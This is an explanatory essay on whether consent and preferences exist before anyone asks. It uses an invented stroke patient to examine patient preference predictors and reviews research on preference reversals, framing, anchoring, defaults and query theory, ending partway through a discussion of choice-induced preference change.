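# Constructed preferences and whether consent exists before anyone asks

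## What is being predicted when someone predicts consent?

To predict consent is to forecast whether a person would agree to something, either before anyone has asked her or because nobody can. This matters most in medicine. Roughly a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when a key decision about their care is due, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, an article on digital tools for such cases. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, a proposal to use AI, starts from the problem that most people leave no written instructions for that situation, and that the instructions people do leave often don't cover the decision they end up facing. So doctors and relatives try to work out what the patient would have wanted, and some researchers would like statistical models to help them.

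All of this assumes that the patient already had a preference to discover. Many psychologists who study decisions doubt that, at least for some decisions. They think people often form a preference while someone is asking them for it, and that the way they are asked affects the preference they form. If that is true of a particular patient, then a forecast of her answer is partly a forecast of how someone would have put the question. How much this undermines the forecast depends on what it was meant to predict, which is less obvious than it sounds.

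### Preferences, permissions and the people who decide

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it concerns value, belongs to somebody, and compares one thing with another. Ranking an early death at home above a longer life in hospital is a preference in this sense, but disliking hospitals is not one on its own, because it involves no comparison.

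Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to state or show a preference, such as a doctor's question at the bedside, a choice between two options or a request to name a price. A pre-existing preference is one the person already holds, and elicitation only reveals it. A constructed preference is one the person forms during elicitation, and the procedure helps shape it.

Consent is permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. *Consent* (Dougherty 2021) describes it as releasing other people from duties. A surgeon has a duty not to cut people open, and a patient who consents to an operation lifts that duty for that operation. Consent always applies to a particular act under a particular description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer exam,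 which does not mean he has agreed to the same touch for some other purpose.

Informed consent is consent that a person gives voluntarily, with the capacity to decide, after receiving and understanding the relevant information. In modern medicine, a substantial intervention on a capable adult is, roughly speaking, impermissible without it, even if her physicians recommend the intervention and it would do her good. If she agreed several times last week but has since changed her mind, her earlier agreement no longer makes the intervention permissible.

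A patient who cannot decide needs a surrogate, often a relative, to decide for her. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), if the patient has named nobody, clinicians in most US states work down a fixed list of relationships to find one. The surrogate is supposed to follow an order of priority rather than personal preference. In the orthodox order, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the patient's advance directive comes first, meaning the instructions she left while competent. Without one, the surrogate applies substituted judgment, choosing what the patient would have chosen if competent. The surrogate relies on the patient's best interests, meaning what would be good for her, only if too little is known of her values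 or she was never competent.

A patient preference predictor is a statistical or AI model that forecasts which treatment a patient would choose. Shalowitz and colleagues described an early version, which they called a "population-based treatment indicator". In their example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. A clinician enters his circumstances and characteristics, and the program uses the preferences of similar people to estimate how likely he would be to want antibiotics. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed the predictor under its present name. Critics objected that a patient's demographic group is the wrong basis for a decision that ought to reflect her own values, and proponents responded with a personalized version. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues,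 2026) defends this version against its own critics. It would use a large language model further trained on material by or about the individual patient.

### Ines

Ines, an invented patient, is unconscious after a severe stroke. Her doctors must decide whether to begin long-term ventilation, in which a machine would breathe for her for months, perhaps years. She never considered whether she would want this, left no directive about it, and said nothing to her family that bears on it.

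Suppose also that if a doctor had asked Ines last month, the chance of her saying yes would have been 80% if the doctor spoke of survival and 40% if the doctor spoke of death. The facts would have been the same in both conversations, since if 70 of 100 patients survive, 30 die. A change in choice that comes from describing the same options in different words is called a framing effect. The numbers here are invented, and the next section discusses how large framing effects are and how well they replicate.

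Let *q* be the share of doctors who would have spoken of survival when asking Ines. Her overall chance of saying yes is then 0.8*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.4*q*. If the doctors split evenly, this is 60%, although her chance would be 80% in one conversation and 40% in the other. The best single guess is "yes" if more than a quarter of the doctors would speak of survival and "no" if fewer would, so the forecast can change without any change in Ines.

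### Reading off an answer, or making one up on the spot

There are two broad views of what happens when a doctor asks such a question: the patient already has a ranking of the options and reports it, or she forms one only when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic's review of the research, *The Construction of Preference* (1995), contrasts the two by asking whether people consult a "master list" of their preferences or build them on the spot.

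The picture of the list implies that a person's ranking should not depend on how someone describes the options, so long as the descriptions are equivalent, or on the method used to elicit it. Theories of rational choice adopt this as the principle of invariance. For comparison, someone can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance, or by placing each in turn on a sliding scale and comparing the readings. Both methods give the same order because the objects have weights before anyone weighs them. If preferences were like that, Ines's two conversations should have ended the same way, and any difference between them would be a fault in the method of elicitation.

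If patients construct their preferences when asked, there may be no error when different questions get different answers. The patient builds an answer from whatever the situation offers, and a different question offers different material. Slovic lists some ways people might do this: they focus on the feature that seems most important, start from a number and adjust it, or ignore whatever the options have in common. He does not claim this for every choice, and has in mind decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

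Slovic opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, which he takes from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. It distinguishes more views than the two pictures do. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that values exist as body temperature does and that people report them as best they can, possibly with bias. The second calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which represents the view that preferences are constructed when people are asked. Ines's numbers are hard to reconcile with the second view, since someone who knows that seven eights are fifty-six does not waver when the teacher changes her tone. They fit the other two views equally well. Ines may have had a settled view of life on a machine, with talk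 of death (or of survival) pulling her report away from it, or she may have had no settled view. The 80 and the 40 alone cannot decide between these possibilities, and much of the argument over constructed preferences is about what further evidence could.

The same account need not fit every patient. In *Beyond Information*, a commentary for physicians, Epstein and Peters (2009) write that a patient with an ordinary cold probably has stable preferences about what to do, because the situation is familiar and the stakes are low. A patient who has just learned that she has cancer may have no preferences ready to report, so she constructs them by applying more basic values and beliefs. They imagine two well-informed men with localized prostate cancer. One fears that surgery can spread the disease, while the other wants surgery because he wants all the cancer out. In a case like this, the fears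 and convictions exist before anyone asks, even if a ranking of the treatments does not. Ines, likewise, may have had strong feelings about independence or her family without ever having applied them to the question of a ventilator.

Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic, writing about surveys that put a money value on the environment, distinguished between askers who act as archaeologists, uncovering what is already there, and those who act as architects, building something defensible. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, took up the comparison and called for a "building code" to guard against faults in the construction. Slovic reports an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean that if patients construct their preferences while a doctor informs them and frames the options, the doctor is helping to construct those preferences and should do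 so consciously and without dominating the patient. Predicting the outcome of such a conversation therefore requires accounting for the doctor as well as the patient.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique of personalized predictors, phrases the question that clinicians and families ask themselves as "What would this patient have wanted?" This contains at least four separate questions, and answering any one of them leaves the others more or less open.

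*Does the person already have a preference?* This concerns Ines's state of mind last month, before the stroke and before any conversation. She had never compared ventilation with the alternative, so her preferences seem to have had a gap there. Logicians who study preference distinguish kinds of gap. Some can close in only one way, because the person lacks a ranking only until she reflects or learns more, and reflection would lead her to one particular answer. Others could close in several ways, and it is undetermined which. Others never close, because the person cannot compare the options. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. If Ines's gap could close in only one way, it may seem that she had a preference all along and had yet to discover it. But we cannot infer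 which kind of gap it was from the fact that she never thought about ventilation.

*Is there a fact about what she would answer?* This question is about a counterfactual, what she would say if asked, and it is separate from whether she has a preference. A patient with no view of her own may be perfectly predictable because she agrees to whatever her doctor recommends. Another may have a firm view and still be unpredictable, because on a bad day she would say whatever she thought would spare her daughter. Earp and colleagues hope that a personalized model could infer a patient's underlying preferences and values and, from these, what she would choose. This works only to the extent that her choice follows from her preferences.

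In Ines's case, the counterfactual is also incomplete until someone words the question, and even then it yields a percentage. It is disputed whether the 80% reflects other people's ignorance of a definite fact about her or the absence of any such fact. Nobody can ask her now, and Earp and colleagues point out that if she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. Researchers therefore ask healthy people instead. In one scenario collected by Shalowitz and colleagues, people imagine a major stroke, a coma and a breathing machine, then report what they would have told their doctor if the doctor had asked about reviving them. So the data behind the forecasts are themselves people's reports of what they would have answered.

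*Has she consented?* A person can want an operation without having agreed to it, or agree to one she does not much want. Dougherty lists as an open question whether a mental attitude is enough for consent or whether some outward behavior is also needed. Medical practice seems to require some expression of consent, though this can be as slight as not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe. Ines never expressed consent to ventilation, and it is hard to see how she could have had an attitude of acquiescence toward a treatment she had never considered.

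The phrase "presumed consent" makes this question look easier than it is because it has two meanings. It can mean that the patient has presumably consented tacitly, or that she presumably would have consented if she had been capable of deciding, which philosophers call hypothetical consent. An emergency doctor who treats an unconscious stranger usually needs only the weaker, hypothetical claim, which most people would accept. That leaves open whether hypothetical consent is a kind of consent or only a claim about consent that never took place.

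*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) splits substituted judgment into two parts. The first is a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had the capacity. The second is the normative claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. Someone could accept that the forecast is accurate and still reject the normative claim. People generally reject a similar claim for patients who are awake, since a surgeon who knows for certain that his patient will say yes is still expected to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of informed consent raises the harder case of a patient who refuses a treatment that a highly reliable algorithm predicts she would be glad to have undergone.

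Something other than consent may also make an act permissible. Some supporters of opt-out organ donation justify it by the great benefit to the recipient and the much smaller harm to the deceased, so they need no claim about what the deceased would have said. A prediction can matter even if it doesn't count as permission. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that predictions of what a child will later want cannot support substituted judgment in the adult sense, but may still inform a judgment about the child's best interests.

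Ines's case adds a difficulty that these cases lack. She would probably have said yes to ventilation if her doctor had spoken of survival, and no if her doctor had spoken of death. A doctor who favors ventilation can truthfully report the first forecast, and a colleague who opposes it can truthfully report the second. If a correct forecast gives permission, somebody has to say which of these two does.

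## What shows that people form preferences while being asked?

Ines's two forecasts are a problem only if real people answer the way she does. Inconsistent answers alone would not show much, because even people with settled preferences misread questions, get bored and change their minds. The evidence that is hardest to explain away comes from a non-medical setting in which psychologists could work out how much inconsistency carelessness alone would produce and compare it with what they found.

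### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed students pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In each pair, the "P bet" offered a high probability of a modest win, and the "$ bet" offered a smaller chance of a large one. One P bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The matching $ bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

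In the first experiment, 173 male students went through the pairs and picked the bet they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. Anyone who would rather play the P bet ought to want more money for it. The students picked the P bet about half the time, yet 70% of them never priced a P bet above its partner. Of the 173, 127 put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and these ratings were just as high for the choices they later contradicted, so indifference does not explain the reversals.

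The students in that experiment did not gamble, so perhaps they were not trying very hard. In a later one, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. The experimenter went through every pair with each student three times, reminding them of their earlier answers and asking for a considered final choice. He asked for prices using a procedure that rewarded honesty. The student named a selling price, and the wheel then produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet for that offer, and otherwise she played it. If she asked too much, she could miss a good offer, and if she asked too little, she could sell for less than the bet was worth to her. Even so, six of the 14 reversed at every opportunity and five more did so sometimes.

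The experimenter then tried to persuade eleven of them to change their answers. If gentler arguments failed, he described a game. A student who says the $ bet is worth X points should be willing to buy it from him for X. Since she would rather play the P bet, she should be willing to swap. She then sells him the P bet at her own price for it, which is lower than X. She again has no bets, but she has lost points, and he can repeat the game. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about this game. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

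Slips of attention remain the obvious alternative explanation, and Lichtenstein and Slovic tested it with some algebra. The answers in the first experiment divided like this, as shares of the total:

| | Priced the P bet higher | Priced the $ bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Call the top row *a* and *b* and the bottom row *c* and *d*. Suppose that in a share *p* of cases the student truly prefers the P bet, and that students sometimes report the opposite of the truth, at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The two error rates cancel out of the equations, leaving

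*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

The right-hand side came to 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments, but *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half. No mixture of true preferences and slips of this kind could therefore have produced the answers.

The model assumes that a slip is equally likely in either direction. That may be wrong for prices, since a bet that can pay $16 leaves more room for a mistakenly high price than a bet that can pay at most $4. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, reproduced the usual pattern and timed the choices. People took significantly longer to make choices that they later contradicted. The researchers explain the results by noisy evaluations together with a tendency to overprice long shots, so noise probably explains part of the pattern even if it cannot explain all of it.

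Lichtenstein and Slovic had a further reason to think that people choose and price in different ways. In the remaining experiment, they analyzed the answers of 66 students who named buying prices for bets in 49 pairs. Students chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet carried the larger possible loss and 34% of the time when it did not, but the size of the loss made no difference to the prices. The size of the win affected the prices but had almost no correlation with the choices. They concluded that someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win, because it is already in dollars, and then adjusts downward by too little to allow for the odds. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. One student explained that his assessment of the $ bet changed in the pricing task because "it wasn't being compared with something."

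### Why one ranking cannot produce a reversal

A defender of pre-existing preferences might hope that choosing and pricing reveal the same order of preference and differ only in how they express it, as a pan balance and a sliding scale both rank objects by weight.

A person who chooses the P bet but puts a higher price on the $ bet cannot be drawing both answers from a single ranking. Suppose she had one ranking that covered both bets and every sum of money, with larger sums always higher. Her price for each bet would be the sum she ranked level with it. If her price for the $ bet were higher, she would have to rank the $ bet above the P bet, yet she chose the P bet. Changing the units or stretching part of the scale does not help, because neither changes the order.

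One of the assumptions must therefore be false. Her ranking may have changed between the tasks. It may be circular, so that she prefers the $ bet to $5, $5 to the P bet, and the P bet to the $ bet. Or her answers in at least one of the two tasks do not simply reflect her ranking.

Economists had an interest in finding a fourth way to explain preference reversals away. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." They tightened the controls and paid some participants according to their answers. Among participants who chose the P bet, a little over half priced the $ bet higher without real money at stake, and about 70% did with it. Some economists now doubt that the money made reversals more common, but it did not eliminate them. Lichtenstein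 and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

Experience reduces preference reversals to some degree. Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether reduced the incidence of reversals in 1996. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the bets being played before they decided. This made the usual reversals less common, but they were still more common than the opposite kind.

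A person with a circular ranking could choose one bet yet price the other higher, and report her preferences accurately both times, so this explanation of reversals needs testing. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested it on 184 people using a $ bet with a 25% chance of £50 and a P bet with an 80% chance of £12. Each person chose repeatedly between each bet and various sure sums, and the sum at which she switched was taken as her value for the bet. She also chose directly between the two bets eight times and priced each bet four times with a slider. If circular rankings caused reversals, the values inferred from choices should have conflicted with the direct choices about as often as the slider prices did.

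The values inferred from people's choices produced 12 reversals of the usual kind, in which someone chooses the P bet but values the $ bet more highly, and one of the opposite kind. The prices the same people set with a slider produced 117 and one. Of those 117 people, 85 priced the $ bet above £12, which is more than the P bet could pay, and still chose the P bet on all eight occasions. On average, people priced the $ bet at £18.32, although their choices implied a value of £6.55.

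So circular rankings account for little, and the two tasks seem to call on different mental processes. People are fairly consistent within each task. Those who priced one $ bet highly also priced another $ bet highly (a rank correlation of 0.915), but their prices for a $ bet were only weakly correlated with the value implied by their choices (0.165). Loomes and Pogrebna treat choices as a baseline for convenience and stay agnostic about what a true preference would be. They don't claim that choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it, which is more or less the position of Slovic's first umpire. Their results are compatible with a ranking that existed all along and that people report only when they choose. The results rule out a ranking that people report however they are asked, which is the kind a forecaster would like patients to have.

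Doctors and researchers sometimes ask patients for such numbers. *Making Better Decisions* (Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein, 2005) describes three common methods of measuring how bad a state of health would be. In a time trade-off, the patient says how much of her life she would give up to spend the rest in perfect health. In a standard gamble, she says how large a risk she would accept for the chance of a cure. On a rating scale, she places the condition between death and perfect health. Researchers then put the numbers into a formula that recommends a treatment.

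In one study, 63 men aged 55 to 75 valued the possible outcomes of prostate cancer by time trade-off and by rating scale. The two methods led to different recommendations for 21% to 52% of the men, depending on how severe the researchers assumed the cancer to be. Only two of the 63 put the outcomes in the same order both times. In another study, 60 physicians valued the outcomes of heart disease by rating scale and by standard gamble, and for 60% of them the recommended treatment depended on the method. Ordinary inconsistency must account for some of this, but nobody applied Lichtenstein and Slovic's algebra to find out how much. The pattern extends beyond medicine and bets of one type. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (2025), Imai, Nunnari and colleagues combined 812 estimates of people's attitudes to risk from 166 papers and found that these also depend systematically on the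 procedure.

### Describing the same outcomes in different words

Choosing and pricing are different tasks, but a framing experiment keeps the task the same and changes only the description, which is closer to what happened to Ines.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between a program under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Although these options were the same as the first group's, only 22% chose the certain one.

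In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, the wording sets the point from which people count gains and losses. When they read "saved", they tend to start from 600 deaths and count every survivor as a gain. When they read "die", they tend to start from no deaths and count every death as a loss. They then feel each additional gain or loss less than the one before. Saving 600 people does not feel three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. Losing 600 does not feel one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-thirds chance of losing 600 looks better than losing 400 for certain.

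A forecaster who knew that these students were facing this decision, but not which wording they had read, could have done no better than to predict the gamble every time, and would have been right for about 53% of them. Knowing which wording each student had read, and nothing else about the student, would have raised that to about 75%.

The framing effect has been replicated, but at a smaller size. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original. If the two shares are equally far from 50%, that means about 63% against 37% choosing the sure option. A meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger (1998) of 136 papers on many kinds of framing found an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly 57% against 43%. Almost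 all researchers in the field accept that the effect is real, but the original 50-point gap is much larger than one should expect from an arbitrary choice of wording.

Researchers disagree about what causes framing effects. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, David Mandel (2014) pointed out that "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" can naturally mean at least 200 and at least 400. People who read the sentences that way are comparing different options, so their preferences may be stable. When Mandel added the word "exactly," the framing effect disappeared. Wording can also imply advice. A doctor who speaks of survival may seem to favor the treatment, and a patient influenced by that is not necessarily confused. Both explanations mean we should describe fewer people as having no prior preference, but a patient's answer is still hard to predict because it depends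 on the doctor's words.

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. They report that all three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living than when they gave the probability of dying.

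Surgery is harder to describe neutrally because it kills some patients immediately but saves more in the long run. Of 100 patients, 90 survive the operation and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 survive radiation but only 22 are alive after five years. Tversky and Kahneman later reported that, in one comparison, 18% of respondents overall chose radiation when they saw the survival figures and 44% when they saw the mortality figures. Hearing that ten patients in a hundred die during surgery seems to affect people more than hearing that ninety survive, and the wording influenced physicians no less than patients.

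How often this happens in clinics is much less certain. Epstein and Peters point out that researchers have learned about constructed preferences mostly from controlled experiments and know little about what happens between a patient and her physician. A Cochrane review by Elie Akl and colleagues (2011) pooled eleven comparisons of positively and negatively worded health messages and found little or no average difference in how persuasive they seemed, although the estimate was imprecise. McNeil and colleagues gave hypothetical patients a single sheet of figures and a decision in which short-term and long-term outcomes conflicted. A patient who talks to her surgeon for half an hour and hears the figures both ways may be less easily swayed by the wording.

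### Anchors and the prices people build on them

An anchor is a number that people happen to consider before they give a number of their own. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein describe an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to get rid of one migraine. People who saw no anchor offered $10. People offered $3.20 on average after comparing the medicine with a price of $1.90, and $17.80 after comparing it with a price of $19. Most adults know what a headache is like, so ignorance of the product is unlikely to explain these differences.

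In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students items such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each item, and then stated the most they would pay. The students were making real purchases. Those with digits in the upper half offered between 57% and 107% more, depending on the item, than those in the lower half. Yet nearly all the students offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated bottle of wine than for an ordinary one.

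In another experiment, students heard an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds. One group said whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and another group said whether they would for 50 cents. Both groups then named the payment they would want for listening to the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 50-cent group demanded about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group about 40 cents. Both groups asked for sensibly larger payments for longer noises. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. People have no firm idea of what the first item is worth to them, so an arbitrary number determines their first answer, but they keep later answers consistent with it.

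If that is right, the consistency of a person's answers is weaker evidence that she had preferences before being asked. The students' answers were consistent with one another and still depended on their social security numbers. A patient may say that two months on a ventilator would be worse than two weeks, and that a ventilator would be worse than a feeding tube. Her answers show that she can rank these outcomes, but not that she had a limit in mind before a doctor mentioned one.

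Anchoring on prices has held up less well than the other findings. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment and found an effect in the same direction, but it was much smaller and not statistically significant. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis (2012) had already found weak effects, if any, for ordinary goods and for lotteries. A later meta-analysis of anchoring on what people will pay or accept, by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides (2021), found a moderate effect on average. These results suggest that an irrelevant number sometimes moves a price, but seldom by as much as 100%. The observation about coherence does not depend on the size of the effect, but it matters less if the irrelevant number shifts people only slightly.

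### Forms with a box already ticked

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein report that New Jersey and Pennsylvania both offered drivers a choice between expensive car insurance with a full right to sue and cheaper insurance with a limited one. New Jersey made the limited right the default, and 79% of its drivers took it. Pennsylvania made the full right the default, and 70% took it. The two populations may differ in other ways, but when researchers assigned people to one of these defaults in an experiment, 53% chose the full right when it was the default and 23% when the limited right was. Defaults have the same effect on a national scale in organ donation, the best-known example.

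Defaults also affect advance directives, which usually take priority when others decide for an incapacitated patient. In *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care*, Scott Halpern and colleagues (2013) gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three versions of the form. When comfort-oriented care was already ticked, 77% of patients kept it. When life-extending care was ticked, 43% rejected it in favor of comfort. On the ordinary form, with nothing ticked, 61% chose comfort. The researchers then told the patients about the defaults and let them revise their forms, but hardly anyone did.

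These were patients completing a document that could govern their own deaths, not students imagining an illness. If a ticked box never turns anyone away from the option it marks, then about 43% of the patients would have chosen comfort on any version of the form, about 23% would have chosen something else on any version, and the directives of the remaining 34% or so depended on the form they received. A surrogate reading a completed directive cannot tell which group the patient belonged to. These shares are inferred from averages across different patients, and with only 132 of them the true shares could be some way off.

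Halpern and colleagues suggested that patients may not hold deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care, but there are other possible explanations for the default effect. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein note that people may take the default as a recommendation, want to avoid the effort of changing it, or be reluctant to give up something that already seems to be theirs. A patient who reads the ticked box as her hospital's advice, and who has always wanted to follow her doctors' advice, is acting on a preference she already had, though not one about comfort care. A patient who is too tired to read the form has formed no preference at all. So only some of the 34% will have formed a view about their care while filling in the form.

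Defaults have replicated better than anchors. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies and found an average effect of about 0.68 standard deviations, though results varied widely and in a few studies defaults did nothing or backfired. In 2020, Halpern's group published a larger trial of the directives, with 515 seriously ill patients. The defaults again affected what patients chose but made no detectable difference to how many days they spent alive and out of the hospital, so changing what patients write down may change their care less than one would expect.

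### How a question can produce a preference

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms by which people might form preferences on the spot. Two of them are detailed enough to show how the question influences those preferences.

In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson noted that people can decide in many ways, most of which take less effort than weighing everything. A person can score every option on every feature, multiply each score by how much that feature matters to her, and add up the results. She can also look only at the feature that matters most, or eliminate options that fail some minimum and see what remains. Payne, Bettman and Johnson estimated the effort of each strategy by counting its elementary steps, such as reading a figure, comparing two figures or multiplying them, and used simulations to see how closely its choices matched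 those of full weighing. In their account, people choose a strategy by trading accuracy against effort, given the number of options, the time available and the way the information is laid out. Under time pressure, their participants first worked faster, then considered less of the information, and finally switched to a simpler strategy.

Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein mention a choice that fits this account. Many patients with newly diagnosed Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, can have chemotherapy every two weeks for about six months, or every week for about three months with possibly more long-term harm. In an invented example, a patient gives brevity a weight of 5, and comfort during treatment and long-term safety a weight of 4 each. Out of ten, she scores the short treatment 8, 3 and 4 on these features, and the long one 4, 7 and 6. If she weighs everything, the long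 treatment scores 72 and the short one 68. If she is exhausted and looks only at what matters most to her, she picks the short one because it scores higher on brevity. Her scores and weights are the same in both cases. A doctor who gives her a clear table and a weekend to decide makes the long treatment more likely, and a doctor who needs an answer by noon makes the short one more likely.

This may partly explain preference reversals. People asked to price a bet can easily start from the amount of money, while people asked to choose between bets can easily compare the odds directly. People also priced a bet differently when its chance of winning was written as 108/130 rather than as a decimal, which makes sense if they give less weight to figures that are hard to use.

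Query theory, which Johnson, Elke Weber and colleagues developed, holds that a question influences preferences through memory. In *Aspects of Endowment* (2007), Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan propose that a person who has to value something answers a series of questions from memory, one after another, such as "What would be good about having this?" and "What would be good about not having it?" Recalling the answers to one question makes it harder to recall the answers to the next, much as naming a few of one's cousins can make the others harder to think of. The person therefore thinks of more reasons in answer to the first question, and those reasons count for more. The task influences which question comes first. Someone who owns a mug begins with reasons to keep it, while someone who could have either the mug or some money begins with reasons to take the money.

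Suppose Ines has five reasons for long-term ventilation and five against it in memory, however her doctor describes the choice. She recalls 80% of the reasons on the side she considers first and 40% of those on the other, and she chooses the side with more reasons recalled. If her doctor speaks of survival and she starts with the reasons for ventilation, she recalls four for and two against, and says yes. If her doctor speaks of death and she starts with the reasons against, the counts are reversed and she says no.

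Another patient has fifteen reasons in favor and five against. If he begins with the reasons in favor, he thinks of twelve of them and two against. If he begins with the reasons against, he thinks of four of them and six in favor. He says yes both times. With these recall rates, the order decides the matter only when neither side has more than twice as many reasons as the other. Query theory therefore implies that people are more changeable the more evenly balanced their possible reasons for and against an option are, so not everyone is as changeable as Ines. This suggests that a forecaster should consider how lopsided a patient's reasons are as well as which side has more.

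The best support for the theory comes from experiments that change the order in which people list their reasons. In Johnson, Häubl and Keinan's mug study, owners wanted more for a mug than non-owners thought it was worth, as is common, but the gap disappeared when people listed their reasons in the opposite of the usual order. *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (Weber et al., 2007) reports a similar result with gift certificates. People normally demand more for waiting than they will give up to avoid waiting, and reversing the order of the questions removed the difference. Without these experiments, the lists could be dismissed as rationalizations, with people deciding first and thinking up reasons afterwards. But if that were all, the order in which an experimenter asks for the reasons should make no difference.

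The evidence is limited because much of it comes from the researchers who proposed the theory. Participants also had to type out their reasons, which many people do not do before deciding, and the decisions concerned mugs and gift certificates. Isaac Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) extended the account to defaults in a study of light bulbs. People tended to think of reasons for the bulb they already had before reasons for the alternative, and to think of more reasons for the bulb they had. A patient looking at a ticked box on an advance directive plausibly does the same, but she may go through her reasons more than once when the choice is about dying.

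## Does being asked, or choosing, change what a person wants?

Framing, anchors and defaults affect the answer a person gives at the time. Being asked might also change what the person wants later. If Ines's doctor had asked her about ventilation last month, and she had said yes, she might have wanted it more afterward than if the subject had never come up. Her next answer would then depend partly on her first one. Psychologists have looked for such lasting changes since the 1950s, and some of their best-known evidence turned out to have a statistical flaw.

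### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products such as toasters and coffee makers. He let each woman choose one of two products to keep, then asked her to rate them all again. After choosing between two products they had rated about equally, the women tended to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this effect the spreading of alternatives and the procedure the free-choice paradigm. Later researchers found the same pattern in amnesic patients, four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys (described in Izuma and Murayama, 2013, *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*).

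Lee and Holyoak (2024) note that psychologists have commonly explained spreading by cognitive dissonance. On this theory, a person who has turned down something she likes feels an uncomfortable inconsistency, which she relieves by deciding that she never liked the thing that much. Self-perception theory, which does not require discomfort, holds that people learn what they like partly by observing what they do, much as they learn about other people. A woman who has picked a toaster therefore concludes that she must like toasters. On both theories, choosing changes the preference.

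### A gap that opens when nothing has changed

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that Brehm's procedure would produce spreading, a wider gap between people's ratings of the chosen and rejected options, even if their preferences never changed.

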